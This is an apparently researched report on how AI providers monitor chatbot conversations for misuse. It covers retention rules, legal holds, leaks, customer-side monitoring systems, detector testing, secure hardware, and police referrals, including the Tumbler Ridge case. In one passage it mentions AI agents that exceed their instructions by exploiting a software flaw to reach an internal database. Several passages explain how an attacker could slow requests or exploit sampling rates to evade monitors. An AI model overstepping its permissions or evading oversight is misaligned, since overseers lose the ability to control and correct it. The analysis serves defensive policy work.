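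The best-known evidence from everyday behaviour concerns government surveillance. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) compared traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after Edward Snowden revealed American surveillance in June 2013. Views fell abruptly, by a fifth or more, and the longer-term trend turned downwards. Reading these articles was legal but could seem suspicious, as with the student's questions. However, other events could have affected interest in terrorism at the same time, and a reader who fears an intelligence agency may not fear a software company.

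Survey figures are larger. Penney (2017), in *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, asked more than 1,200 American internet users how they would react to hypothetical situations. Of these, 62% said they would be less likely to speak or write about certain topics if they knew that the government was monitoring online activity. This is weaker evidence than the fall in Wikipedia traffic, because people often predict their own behaviour badly and a question about surveillance encourages cautious answers.

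None of these studies measured how people react to misuse review by an AI company. A company could find out by showing a randomly chosen group of users a clear notice that staff may read flagged chats, then comparing how often that group and other users ask about health, law or viruses. Software could count the topics without anyone reading the chats. The result might be awkward for the company, because a clearer notice could make users who hadn't known about human review hold back.

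## How long conversations are kept, and who else can obtain them

Suppose the student worries about who might read her questions on bird flu and deletes the chat. It disappears from her ChatGPT history immediately. According to *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, OpenAI then schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it has to keep the chat longer for security or legal reasons. OpenAI gives no time limit for those exceptions. Any lecture notes she saved to ChatGPT's file library stay there until she deletes them separately.

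### Retention periods in late 2026

Retention periods depend on the company, the product and whether software has flagged the text. Anthropic gives its periods for consumers in *How long do you store my data?* and for businesses in *How long do you store my organization’s data?* The last column gives the date of each policy version.

| Service | Ordinary text | Text the user deletes | Flagged text | Classifier scores | Version |
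|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, consumer | Until the user deletes it; temporary chats up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | Longer if security requires it, no period given | No period given | November 2026 |
| ChatGPT, business | Set by the employer | Up to 30 days | Longer if security requires it, no period given | No period given | November 2026 |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days in monitoring logs | Logs expire automatically | Longer if needed to prevent harm, no period given | Up to 30 days in the same logs | November 2026 |
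| Claude, consumer | Until the user deletes it | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years | Up to 7 years if flagged | July 2026 |
| Claude, business apps | Until the user deletes it | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years | Up to 7 years if flagged | June 2026 |
| Claude API | Up to 30 days | Expires automatically | Up to 2 years | Up to 7 years if flagged | June 2026 |
| Gemini app | 18 months by default | Up to 3 years if a reviewer has read it | Up to 3 years if a reviewer has read it | No period given | 2025 for the default, 2026 for the rest |
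| Gemini API | 55 days | Expires automatically | No separate period given | No period given | 2026 |

Anthropic's two-year limit for keeping flagged text is long, and it isn't firm, because the company may also keep chats "as necessary to combat violations of our Usage Policy". But Anthropic does give its users a figure, while ChatGPT users have no way to work out when a flagged chat will be deleted.

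Vague policies are common in the industry. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025) describes a comparison of 28 privacy documents from six American developers, including these three. The researchers found that some of the developers kept chat data indefinitely and that the policies left out essential information about the developers' practices.

Zero data retention (ZDR) also has exceptions. OpenAI may keep encrypted intermediate results from a prompt on its processors for up to 24 hours so that the model doesn't have to process the same text again. It can also withdraw ZDR from a particular customer, with written notice, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". Under this exception, which OpenAI calls Safety Retention, it may store any content its classifiers flag in that customer's use of the models concerned, and staff may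 read it. This exposes far fewer people than a retention rule for every customer would, but OpenAI must first have some reason to suspect a customer.

### What a flag does to the clock

Anthropic normally keeps a deleted chat for 30 days, but can keep it for two years if software flags it. Anthropic doesn't mention in its policy a shorter period for users whom a reviewer later clears, so it may keep an innocent person's chats as long as an attacker's.

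The number of harmless flagged chats a company stores is roughly the number it wrongly flags each week multiplied by the number of weeks it keeps them. A service that wrongly flags 10,000 chats a week and keeps each for two years will eventually hold about a million. If it kept each for 30 days, it would hold about 43,000.

A classifier's score reveals much less than the conversation, but a company can keep it longer. If the student had asked Claude about bird flu and a classifier had flagged her, Anthropic could delete the conversation after two years and keep the score for five more. If the score were still linked to her account during those five years, nobody could check it against what she had written.

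In 2024 Anthropic kept scores for seven years on all products, whether or not it had flagged the text. It now does this only for flagged text, which is a real improvement for most users. However, it has extended its two-year storage of flagged text from consumer and trial services to business customers as well.

Users can unknowingly extend how long their conversations are kept. If someone clicks the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under one of Claude's answers, Anthropic keeps the related data for five years, which its 2025 privacy policy defined as the entire conversation. People who allow Anthropic to train on their chats also agree to have them stored for up to five years, in a form separated from their identity.

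### Flagged chats as training material

Companies also use flagged chats to train better classifiers. Under Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* (2025), since replaced, the company separated flagged text from the user's ID and used it to train internal safety models, including some that generate text. It could link the text to the user again if it needed to enforce its rules. The July 2026 policy still lets Anthropic use flagged chats from people who have opted out of training.

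Whether this improves the classifier depends on how the chats are labeled. If a classifier wrongly flags the student's question and Anthropic adds it to the training data as misuse, the next classifier will be more likely to make the same mistake. A reviewer can prevent this by first marking the question as harmless. Training on it then makes the next classifier less likely to flag similar questions, so other biology students benefit from the privacy she lost. Either way, the flagged chats don't include misuse that the classifier missed.

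Anthropic tells users who allow ordinary training that deleting a chat keeps it out of future models, but not out of models already trained or in training. The same is presumably true of safety models. A classifier produces only a score, so it can hardly repeat the student's words. A safety model that generates text might repeat them, although Anthropic's policy described those models as internal.

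### Anthropic's rule for covered models

Businesses with zero data retention (ZDR) agreements had avoided most of this until 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with some safeguards removed for approved partners. Anthropic required all prompts and outputs on both models to be kept for 30 days, including those from customers who used the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Businesses with ZDR had to turn retention on or stay with older models. Consumers saw no change, because Anthropic already stored their chats.

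SecurityBrief Asia reported at the launch that Anthropic hoped to reduce false positives as well as detect attacks spread across many requests. The company promised not to use the text to train new Claude models or for any purpose other than safety. That didn't clearly rule out training classifiers, which would be an obvious way to reduce false positives.

The limits on access and storage were tighter in June than later. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the original text of the rule, let employees read a conversation only if it was flagged for potential serious harm or the customer asked in writing. They had to use tools that prevented copying and downloading. Anthropic would keep text beyond 30 days only for a safety investigation or if the law required it.

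By October, Anthropic had removed the sentence about those tools and made an automated flag sufficient reason to keep text longer. In November, its separate page on covered models still mentioned only safety investigations, so a customer who read both pages couldn't tell which rule applied. The difference matters because software can raise many more flags than staff can investigate.

### The customers' objections

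Some customers reacted within a day. Reuters' *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) cited a report by The Verge that Microsoft was restricting employees' use of the model while its lawyers assessed the new requirement. Many other businesses declined to use Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of AI reasoning, refused to run its verified tests on the model because Anthropic would have stored the private test questions. The foundation was protecting the test, which would lose its value if the questions got out, rather than anyone's personal data.

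For banks, hospitals and law firms, the difficulty was often legal and administrative. A company that lets a new supplier store sensitive data may have to notify its own customers, rewrite contracts and arrange audits. Rules also restrict who may see some of the material, such as lawyers' confidential advice to clients or reports on drug safety. A promise that only a few Anthropic reviewers would look did not solve that problem. These customers told Anthropic that if a person had to check a flag, it should be one of their own staff, who already had clearance.

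The rule's effect on sales is hard to judge because the models soon became unavailable for a different reason. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, and the company disabled both models for everyone in response. JetStream Security's *AI Advisory* (2026) reports that Fable 5 returned on 1 July with the retention rule still in force.

In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic said it expected the retention rule to be unpopular and to "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow, but called it essential for detecting sophisticated attacks. A company is unlikely to accept such risks for a rule it thinks is useless, so the statement is good evidence that Anthropic thought retention was useful, though not that it chose the right number of days. OpenAI didn't follow, and announced on 19 August that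 it would continue to offer zero data retention on its most capable models.

On 1 September Anthropic announced that it would temporarily restore ZDR for eligible customers. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* called this a reversal, but its headline overstates the change. Thirty-day retention remains the default, and Anthropic applied it to two more models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. The temporary ZDR option now includes Fable 5.2, but it is meant for customers' internal business applications, and Anthropic can withdraw it. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the system meant to replace the temporary option, entered public beta later in November.

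### The New York Times case

A stored conversation can also become evidence in a dispute that doesn't involve the user. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted evidence of how ChatGPT used their articles. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT outputs that it would normally have deleted. Such a duty to keep possible evidence is called a legal hold.

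The order covered people on the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and API customers without zero data retention (ZDR), according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). It didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with ZDR. Someone on a personal plan who deleted a chat about a divorce that summer could no longer have it erased.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025. In October the company was still storing some data from April to September because the Times continued to demand it. This data no longer included conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. OpenAI said it kept the data separately and allowed only a small, audited legal and security team to open it.

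On 7 November 2025, Wang also ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026. The conversations dated from December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order, so OpenAI already had them through its ordinary storage. The publishers could have asked for them even if Wang had never issued that order.

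OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case, and proposed to search them and hand over only the relevant ones. The judges considered users' privacy sufficiently protected by the removal of identifying details and by a protective order, which restricts who may see the evidence and how they may use it. Those are serious protections, but if the removal process missed an identifying detail in just one conversation in 1,000, 20,000 of the conversations would still contain one.

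In July 2026 the publishers suing OpenAI asked for sanctions against it, accusing it of deleting ChatGPT logs (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). By November they were asserting rights in 10.8 million works and awaiting a ruling on summary judgment, a decision without a full trial (Rijo (2026), *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). Whatever the merits of the accusation, it gives other companies a reason to be cautious about deleting records, even though deletion protects users, because a company that deletes too much may have to justify it in court.

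The preservation order did not affect ZDR customers because OpenAI had not stored their conversations. Both companies now propose that customers store the text themselves, which may protect them less well. Neither company has addressed whether a court could demand those logs in a lawsuit against the AI company.

### Leaks

Software faults and careless configuration have exposed stored conversations too. On 20 March 2023, a bug in a component that ChatGPT used for temporary storage let some users see the titles of other people's chats. Some may also have seen the first message of someone else's new chat. OpenAI took the service offline to fix the bug.

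In January 2025, the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could access a database belonging to the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek without a password. The database contained more than a million log entries, including users' chat history. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz reported it, but outsiders don't know whether anyone else had copied the contents first.

Both leaks came from systems that ran the product rather than from a separate store of flagged chats. Such a store would contain fewer conversations, but a leak from it could do more damage to each person exposed, because it would connect them with a suspected crime. The longer a company keeps flagged text, the more people a single leak would expose.

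### Why 30 days?

Anthropic's reasons support keeping some history, but they don't explain why it needs 30 days. In its September announcement, Anthropic argues only that it must store data for "a meaningful period of time". In explaining their retention rules, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives figures for how quickly it finds misuse or how many more cases it would miss if it kept data for less time.

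The 30-day period looks more like a convention than a figure based on measurement. OpenAI also keeps its monitoring logs for 30 days, but Google keeps text from the Gemini API for 55 days, and Anthropic's 2024 policy allowed 90 days for some text. OpenAI and Anthropic also give themselves 30 days to erase chats that users have deleted. Forrester noticed that the period lines up with a White House order on AI companies sharing new models with the government before release. The order is a weak explanation, because it concerns access to models rather than the storage of customers' prompts.

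The published cases don't settle the question. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the 2025 espionage campaign, well within the usual 30-day limit, but it can keep text longer for an investigation. The limit therefore matters mainly for the period before anyone notices an attack, and Anthropic didn't disclose how long that period lasted in this case.

How much history a monitoring system needs depends on how quickly the attacker sends requests. Suppose the system needs to see eight related requests together to recognise an attack. If the attacker sends one every three days, the first and eighth are 21 days apart, so 30 days of history is enough and 14 is not. If the attacker sends one every six days, they are 42 days apart and 30 days is too short. An attacker can read the 30-day rule on Anthropic's website and slow down accordingly, though a slower attack is less useful to someone in a hurry.

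This gives companies a reason to keep the details of their analysis secret. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* says that Anthropic doesn't disclose how much recent traffic its replacement system examines at once. Reports also differ on how long customers must store the text under that system. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* says the text is still kept for 30 days, but on different servers, while The Stack reports that customers can apply their own retention policies. If those policies can be as short as a week, Anthropic doesn't consider 30 days essential in every case.

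Anthropic could test shorter storage periods without collecting anything new. It could rerun its detection system on the operations it has already found, using only 7, 14 or 21 days of history, and count how many it would still have caught. The result would probably overstate how well short storage works, because the sample leaves out attacks too slow for a 30-day system to detect. Testing longer periods is harder because the company has deleted most of the older business text. Consumer accounts often contain years of chats, but searching them for this purpose would further intrude on users' privacy.

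Anthropic could also use the temporary ZDR offer to compare how much misuse it finds with and without retention, because since September some customers have used Fable models with 30 days' retention and others with none. The comparison would be rough, since the customers with ZDR are probably large, regulated companies with good security of their own, and neither count would include undetected misuse. Planting test cases of misuse in both kinds of account would allow a fairer comparison.

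Customers would benefit a lot from even a modestly shorter retention period. If traffic stayed constant, keeping text for seven days instead of 30 would cut the amount stored by 77%, and a court order or a leak would expose that much less. But Anthropic would miss attacks that only the older text would have revealed, and only Anthropic has the records to estimate how many.

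## Monitoring when the provider's staff cannot read the text

A company that shortens its retention period holds less text, but its staff can still read what remains. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each introduced a system that keeps business customers' text long enough to compare requests over time, without letting the company's staff read it. Both systems are for customers who have zero data retention (ZDR) and were reluctant to give it up to use the newest models.

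### Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August and promised to begin the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a buyers' guide from the consultancy Convective, reports that a phased rollout to API customers began on 22 September. OpenAI had also published the white paper by late November, when its developer documentation cited an appendix of it.

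OpenAI's announcement and Convective's summary of the implementation guide together describe the following process:

1. A customer's software sends a prompt, the model answers, and OpenAI's usual automated checks run on that single exchange.
2. If a classifier refers the exchange for further analysis, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and response. It writes them to the customer's own storage on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud.
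3. The record expires after 30 days, and the customer must not set its storage to delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index entry and a reference to the record's location, but no copy.
4. Automated systems analyse related records together.
5. If they find a risk, OpenAI sees only the category and severity of the alert. The customer receives the full alert.
6. OpenAI decides whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate using its own records and may send OpenAI some of them to support an appeal.

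The second step limits what the system can find. If every request in an attack looks ordinary, the classifier refers none of them and detection depends on the sample. Suppose the system samples 5% of exchanges and needs to see eight related requests together to recognise an attack. In an attack of 100 requests, the sample would almost certainly include at least one, but it would have only about a 13% chance of including eight or more. At 20%, it would be nearly certain to include at least eight. Convective doesn't give the real rate, which OpenAI has good reason to keep from attackers.

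OpenAI also has a version called Private Retention, formerly "Eyes Off", which stores the text in encrypted logs on OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI can require particular customers to use it for some models if it gives them written notice first. Staff can't review the logs "unless required by applicable law", and for that exception to work, somebody must be able to decrypt them. In August, OpenAI said that text stored on its infrastructure was encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff don't have, but its November description of Private Retention doesn't mention customer keys.

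### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported the public beta on 24 November. The customer stores its prompts and outputs in its own cloud account and decides who may open them. Once the text is there, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy.

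Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of this traffic for attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons and for signs that someone is using stolen credentials. It also looks for AI agents that exceed their instructions, for instance by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database. When it finds something, it produces a Safety Case, which the customer's security team can collect from its cloud storage or feed into the software it uses for other security alerts. The Safety Case contains no prompts or responses, so the team has to open its own stored copies of them to see what happened.

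Who runs the software depends on where the customer gets the model. Pogorelec reported that on Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed deployments, the cloud company runs the safeguards and the text never leaves that company's environment. Microsoft's service did not yet support the system in late November.

Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, though customers pay their cloud provider for storage and data transfers. In September the company described customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review as separate options, so a customer that wants all three should check that each is switched on.

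| | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Where the text is stored | Customer's cloud account, or OpenAI's infrastructure under Private Retention | Customer's cloud account |
| Who holds the keys | Customer, if it uses its own keys; not specified for Private Retention | Customer, if it uses its own keys |
| What the software analyses | Exchanges referred by a classifier, plus a sample | A rolling window of traffic |
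| What the AI company's staff see | Category and severity of an alert | No text; access to alerts not specified |
| What the customer receives | The full alert | A Safety Case without prompts or outputs |
| Who investigates | The customer | The customer's security team |
| Who acts | OpenAI can restrict the account | The customer; Anthropic's role not specified |
| Suspected child-abuse images | OpenAI keeps them for manual review | Not mentioned in the announcement |

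OpenAI's ZDR exception for suspected child-abuse images still applies under Private Safety Processing. OpenAI explains that the law requires it and other model providers to report apparent abuse material. Anthropic has the same duty and already sends such reports, so it probably needs a similar exception, though its announcement doesn't mention one.

Both systems protect a business from the AI company, but not employees from their employer. If the microbiology student used Claude through a university with Anthropic's system, the university's security staff could read her questions about bird flu. They might recognise the questions as coursework more easily than a stranger at Anthropic would, but she might mind much more if they saw a question about her health.

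### What customer-held keys protect

Encryption scrambles stored text so that nobody can read it without a key. With customer-managed keys, the provider's software must send a request to a key service the customer controls before it can unlock a record. The customer can log or refuse these requests. A refusal can be final. OpenAI's *EKM technical FAQ*, on customer-managed keys for workspaces, warns that existing data stays permanently inaccessible without the customer's keys.

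This protects the text well against a thief who copies the storage or an employee who opens a file out of curiosity. It protects the text much less while software is using it. The model can't answer a scrambled prompt, and the monitoring software can't look for an attack in scrambled records, so both need readable text. Someone who can change the monitoring software could, in principle, make it copy the text elsewhere.

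Convective points out that OpenAI's promise concerns its personnel, while its automated systems still process the content. The customer therefore has to trust both the encryption and OpenAI's internal controls over who can change those systems.

### Can anyone check what the software sends?

Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, considers OpenAI's design entirely feasible and thinks the difficult part is verifying it. He says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that security companies have worked for a generation with signals derived from data instead of the data itself.

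A narrow signal makes verification easier. If OpenAI used 20 categories and five levels of severity, an alert could take only 100 forms. That is less than seven bits of information, which is less than one typed character normally takes up and too little to contain a patient's record. A Safety Case can presumably contain much more, but it goes to a customer who already has the text.

The customer still has to know that no other data leaves. Its access logs can show when the provider's software opened a record, but not what the software did with it. CX Today advises buyers to ask whether the provider keeps metadata, telemetry (automatic reports on how the software runs) and safety signals as well as prompts. For example, under its ordinary ZDR terms, Anthropic temporarily keeps some metadata and hashed representations of prompts if the customer turns on prompt caching. The hashes let software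 recognise a repeated prompt without storing its words.

A customer could test for leaks by planting a distinctive false secret in its prompts and watching for it to appear elsewhere. This might reveal a careless leak, but it could never prove that there were none. An independent audit of the software would provide stronger evidence, at least for the version audited.

### When the customer is the attacker

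Both systems work best when the customer is the victim. A bank wants to know if its API key has been stolen, and its staff can investigate faster than Anthropic can because they know who should be using the key. An employer also has a strong reason to stop an employee who is using its account to attack other companies.

A customer has different incentives if it is the wrongdoer. A group that set up a company to get access would receive the alert about its own attack and could change its methods. A reseller that secretly passes on other people's requests, like the relay in Anthropic's September threat report, would also have little reason to investigate. Such customers also control the storage and could delete the evidence. OpenAI's index might then show that a record was missing, but couldn't restore it.

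OpenAI responds that it receives the category and severity itself and can use them to decide whether to restrict the account. It also continues to check single exchanges. If it needs to see more, it can use Safety Retention, the exception that lets it store and read a particular customer's flagged text. But it has to notify that customer in writing first, which gives a dishonest customer time to stop or leave.

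A category and a severity are weak grounds for cutting off a customer. If alerts were as imprecise as in the earlier worked example, most suspended customers would be innocent, and one of them might be a hospital. OpenAI would do better to ask for an explanation after one alert and use Safety Retention if serious alerts continued. That would give an attacker more time but avoid many wrongful suspensions.

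Anthropic's announcement has no comparable answer. Flags go to the customer, whose staff "take it from there", and the announcement doesn't explain what Anthropic would do if those staff ignored a flag or had caused it themselves. Anthropic does choose who gets the system, and its *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* says organisations have to apply and aren't guaranteed access. Checking applicants should keep out many shell companies, but it wouldn't stop a legitimate customer from turning to crime later.

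Attacks that use several customers' accounts are another problem. Neither announcement explains whether the software can compare different customers' records. That would require unlocking text from several companies in one analysis, which a bank might well refuse to allow. OpenAI could notice that ten customers had received the same kind of alert within an hour, but would then have to ask each one for details.

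### Why the systems leave out consumers

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, Private Safety Processing doesn't cover ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans, which never had zero data retention. Anthropic's system is also for organisations. Neither company said in its announcement why it left out consumers.

One technical obstacle is that most people don't have a cloud storage account to connect to a chatbot. Another is that someone who lost their encryption key could lose years of chats. But other companies have built private processing for consumers, including Meta for WhatsApp. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a system for requests from personal devices in which users' data should be unavailable even to Apple's staff while its servers process it. OpenAI has planned something similar. *Private AI clouds are the future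 of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes the company as saying that the features would make private conversations "inaccessible to anyone else, even OpenAI".

The commercial reasons are probably stronger. While designing its system, Anthropic talked with a quarter of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue. Customers of that size can refuse to buy a model until the terms change, but a student with a monthly subscription has no such bargaining power. Consumer chats are also useful to AI companies as training data. These reasons don't mean that consumers need less protection. Altman (2025), in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, suggested that an AI account may be among the most personally sensitive accounts people ever have.

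The hardest problem is deciding who would review an alert. A business has a security team to do this, but an alert on a personal account would go to the person under suspicion. A student who was wrongly flagged could ignore it, but someone planning an attack would treat it as a warning. To avoid relying on the user, the provider would have to act on the automated alert alone or let a person read the text.

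A company could still give consumers part of the protection by encrypting all their chats, letting only software analyse them, and unlocking a flagged exchange for a reviewer after a second automated check confirmed it was serious. Reviewers would still read some innocent people's chats, but they couldn't browse the rest of a user's history without another reason to unlock it. The possibility of such a design may also affect whether wider staff access counts as legally necessary.

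### Testing a detector without reading live chats

Staff who can't read flagged text also lose an important way to check whether the flags are correct. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic won't use text in its new system to train models or classifiers. The developers need other material to test and improve the detector.

Microsoft researchers Akpinar, Kim and colleagues tried one method on a different problem, chatbot behaviour that might harm users psychologically (*Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, 2026). They looked for eight kinds of behaviour, such as a model claiming to have emotions or helping someone spy on another person. They scored only the model's replies, partly to limit how much sensitive user text people would have to label.

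The researchers began with a written definition of each behaviour, including exceptions and examples. Software generated 700 single prompts and 300 longer scenarios meant to provoke each behaviour. The researchers ran these on several models and had a language model judge each reply three times for every behaviour, taking the majority verdict. This produced 47,062 replies with nearly 374,000 labels, of which 2.7% were positive. One person checked 2,959 of the labels and agreed with 92.4% of them.

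The best detector had two stages, like the misuse screeners described earlier. A simple classifier selected replies for a language model to judge, and the detector flagged a reply only if both stages agreed. Averaged across the eight behaviours, its precision was 86% and its recall 76% on replies that the person had labelled. On the real conversations in WildChat, the first stage cut calls to the language model by 97.1%.

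The 86% might not hold in live use, because the researchers deliberately provoked the behaviours and balanced the sample they gave to the human checker, whereas serious misuse is extremely rare in ordinary traffic. They could estimate precision on outside collections by reading some of the replies the detector flagged, but they couldn't estimate recall there because they hadn't read a representative sample of the replies it didn't flag. Developers can therefore use synthetic data to compare detectors and find obvious weaknesses, but they can't use it to measure how many real attackers a detector misses.

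Scoring only the replies could work quite well for misuse too. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 monitor caught most of its difficult test cases from outputs alone, and checking the prompts as well made almost no difference in cybersecurity. This method exposes less about the user, though a reply can still repeat private details from the prompt. The monitor also loses the prompt's context.

The models used to produce test data may also refuse to handle dangerous material. Akpinar and colleagues had to replace their usual judge for the behaviour that involved violating someone's privacy, because it didn't reliably return a verdict. Developers would probably have the same trouble with conversations about pathogens, unless they used a model with fewer restrictions.

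Customers could supply the missing evidence without sending any text if their security teams investigated each alert and told the provider only whether it was correct. If customers confirmed 80 of 1,000 representative alerts, precision would be about 8%, with a margin of error of under two percentage points. Dishonest customers would report correct alerts as false, and busy ones might not reply, so the provider would have to treat the figure with some caution. Planted tests could help estimate recall.

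### What secure hardware could add

Secure hardware could let customers verify which software reads their text. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer that keeps data encrypted in memory and shields it from the machine's operator, even one with full administrative access. For misuse monitoring, it could work as follows:

1. The provider loads the monitoring software into the protected area.
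2. The hardware calculates a fingerprint of that software and signs it with a key that the provider can't copy. This signed proof is called attestation.
3. The customer's key service compares the fingerprint with that of a version the customer or an auditor has approved.
4. If they match, the key service releases the key, and the software decrypts the text inside the protected area.
5. The software sends out the alert and nothing else.

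Parts of this process already exist. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a system that releases a key only after successful attestation, in that case to protect the AI company's model. Meta's *Private Processing technical whitepaper* explains how attestation lets others check that the right code is running for WhatsApp, and therefore that Meta uses the data only for its stated purpose.

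The protection would also have to cover the specialised chips that run large models. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* considers chips with built-in protection and a secure link from an ordinary processor to the chip. But neither OpenAI's preview of its system nor Anthropic's announcement mentions secure hardware, so customers can't conclude from them that either system has it.

Attestation shows which program is running, but someone still has to verify that the program is safe. This is difficult for misuse monitoring because publishing the classifier would help attackers evade it. A company could instead keep the classifier secret and publish only the surrounding code, which controls what leaves the protected area. An auditor could then confirm that only a category and a severity can get out, without knowing how the classifier chooses them.

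Monitoring over time also makes the design more complicated. Apple requires its servers to keep no personal data after answering a request, which works for a system that only answers requests. A system that looks for attacks spread over many requests has to keep some data between them, so it needs encrypted storage that only approved software can unlock. Every update changes the software's fingerprint, so the customer or auditor has to approve it again, which could delay an urgent fix during a new kind of attack. Customers would also depend on the chip maker, because a flaw in the hardware could expose the text.

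OpenAI is at least exploring these methods. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, by Tetali, the head of its Private Stack team, argues that they can provide stronger guarantees than policy alone, without making routine human access the default. It lists software updates, incidents and appeals among the remaining challenges. Appeals may be the hardest to solve with better hardware, because if a customer disputes an alert but won't share the conversation, OpenAI's staff can't check whether the software was right.

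## Reports to police and demands from governments

If a reviewer concluded that the student was planning to release a flu virus, OpenAI could send her chats to the police without being asked. The company largely sets its own criteria for such reports. The police could also demand her chats, even if no software had ever flagged her. Courts and legal procedures control most of what the company hands over in response to such demands.

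### What American law permits and requires

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act (ECPA) restricts what companies can do with their users' messages, with several exceptions. As de Mello Barreto explains in *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (2025), a company can monitor messages with users' consent, which companies usually try to get through their privacy policies, or if monitoring is necessary to run or protect its service. It can give messages to the police when they present proper legal process, such as a warrant. It can also volunteer them if it reasonably believes that someone is in immediate danger of death or serious physical injury.

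The emergency exception permits a report to the police but doesn't require one, so a company whose staff read what looks like a plan for a murder has no clear duty to report it.

The law is stricter about child sexual abuse material. A provider that detects it must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house, but the law doesn't require the provider to look for it. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI made 126,597 such reports and Anthropic made 15,079. Governments made 146 requests for the content of OpenAI users' chats in the same period. Even allowing for several reports about one user, the authorities receive far more information about suspected crime from OpenAI's own monitoring than from government demands to the company.

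It isn't settled whether the Stored Communications Act, the part of ECPA that covers stored messages, applies to chatbots. On 3 December 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that OpenAI had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She was only deciding whether to keep some evidence secret, so other courts may well disagree. If they agreed, users would lose a legal barrier to voluntary disclosure by the company and would depend more on the promises in its privacy policy.

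### The growth in government requests

OpenAI sorts ordinary government requests into three types. Non-content requests, such as subpoenas, are for details like a user's name, email address and payment information. Content requests, such as search warrants, are for what the user and the model wrote. Emergency requests come from police who want data quickly to prevent a death or serious injury.

| Requests received | Non-content | Content | Emergency |
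|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

Content requests rose more than elevenfold in 18 months, much faster than the number of ChatGPT users. The police have evidently learned that chats can be useful evidence. But the numbers are still tiny for a service of this size. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI responded to 62 of the 75 requests by disclosing content from 84 accounts, up from 17 a year earlier.

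By contrast, OpenAI disclosed data in response to only one of the ten emergency requests it received in late 2025. It doesn't explain why it disclosed nothing in the other nine cases, so outsiders can't tell whether it had no relevant data or thought the danger too remote.

These figures exclude national security requests, which American law lets companies publish only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 such requests for the second half of 2025, affecting between 0 and 249 accounts. Some of these requests can also be for content, so the true number of content requests could be several times the published number. The figures also exclude demands made in private lawsuits, such as a court order in the New York Times case that covered 20 million conversations.

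OpenAI's figures don't show how many users it reports to the police on its own initiative. Its half-yearly reports count only requests from governments, and its transparency page gives no separate total for voluntary referrals.

### Tumbler Ridge

The best-known decision about a voluntary referral is OpenAI's choice not to make one. In June 2025, the company's software detected a ChatGPT account in which Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, had been discussing gun violence. Reviewers had to decide whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it. The company's head of global policy, O'Leary (2026), later wrote to the Canadian government that OpenAI made no report because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

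According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy at McGill University, OpenAI also said it was cautious because it feared that "over-enforcement" could harm young people, for example if police turned up unannounced at their door.

Van Rootselaar opened a second account, and OpenAI's system for recognising banned users who return missed her. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself. About 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI found the second account only after the police released her name, and then reported the account to them.

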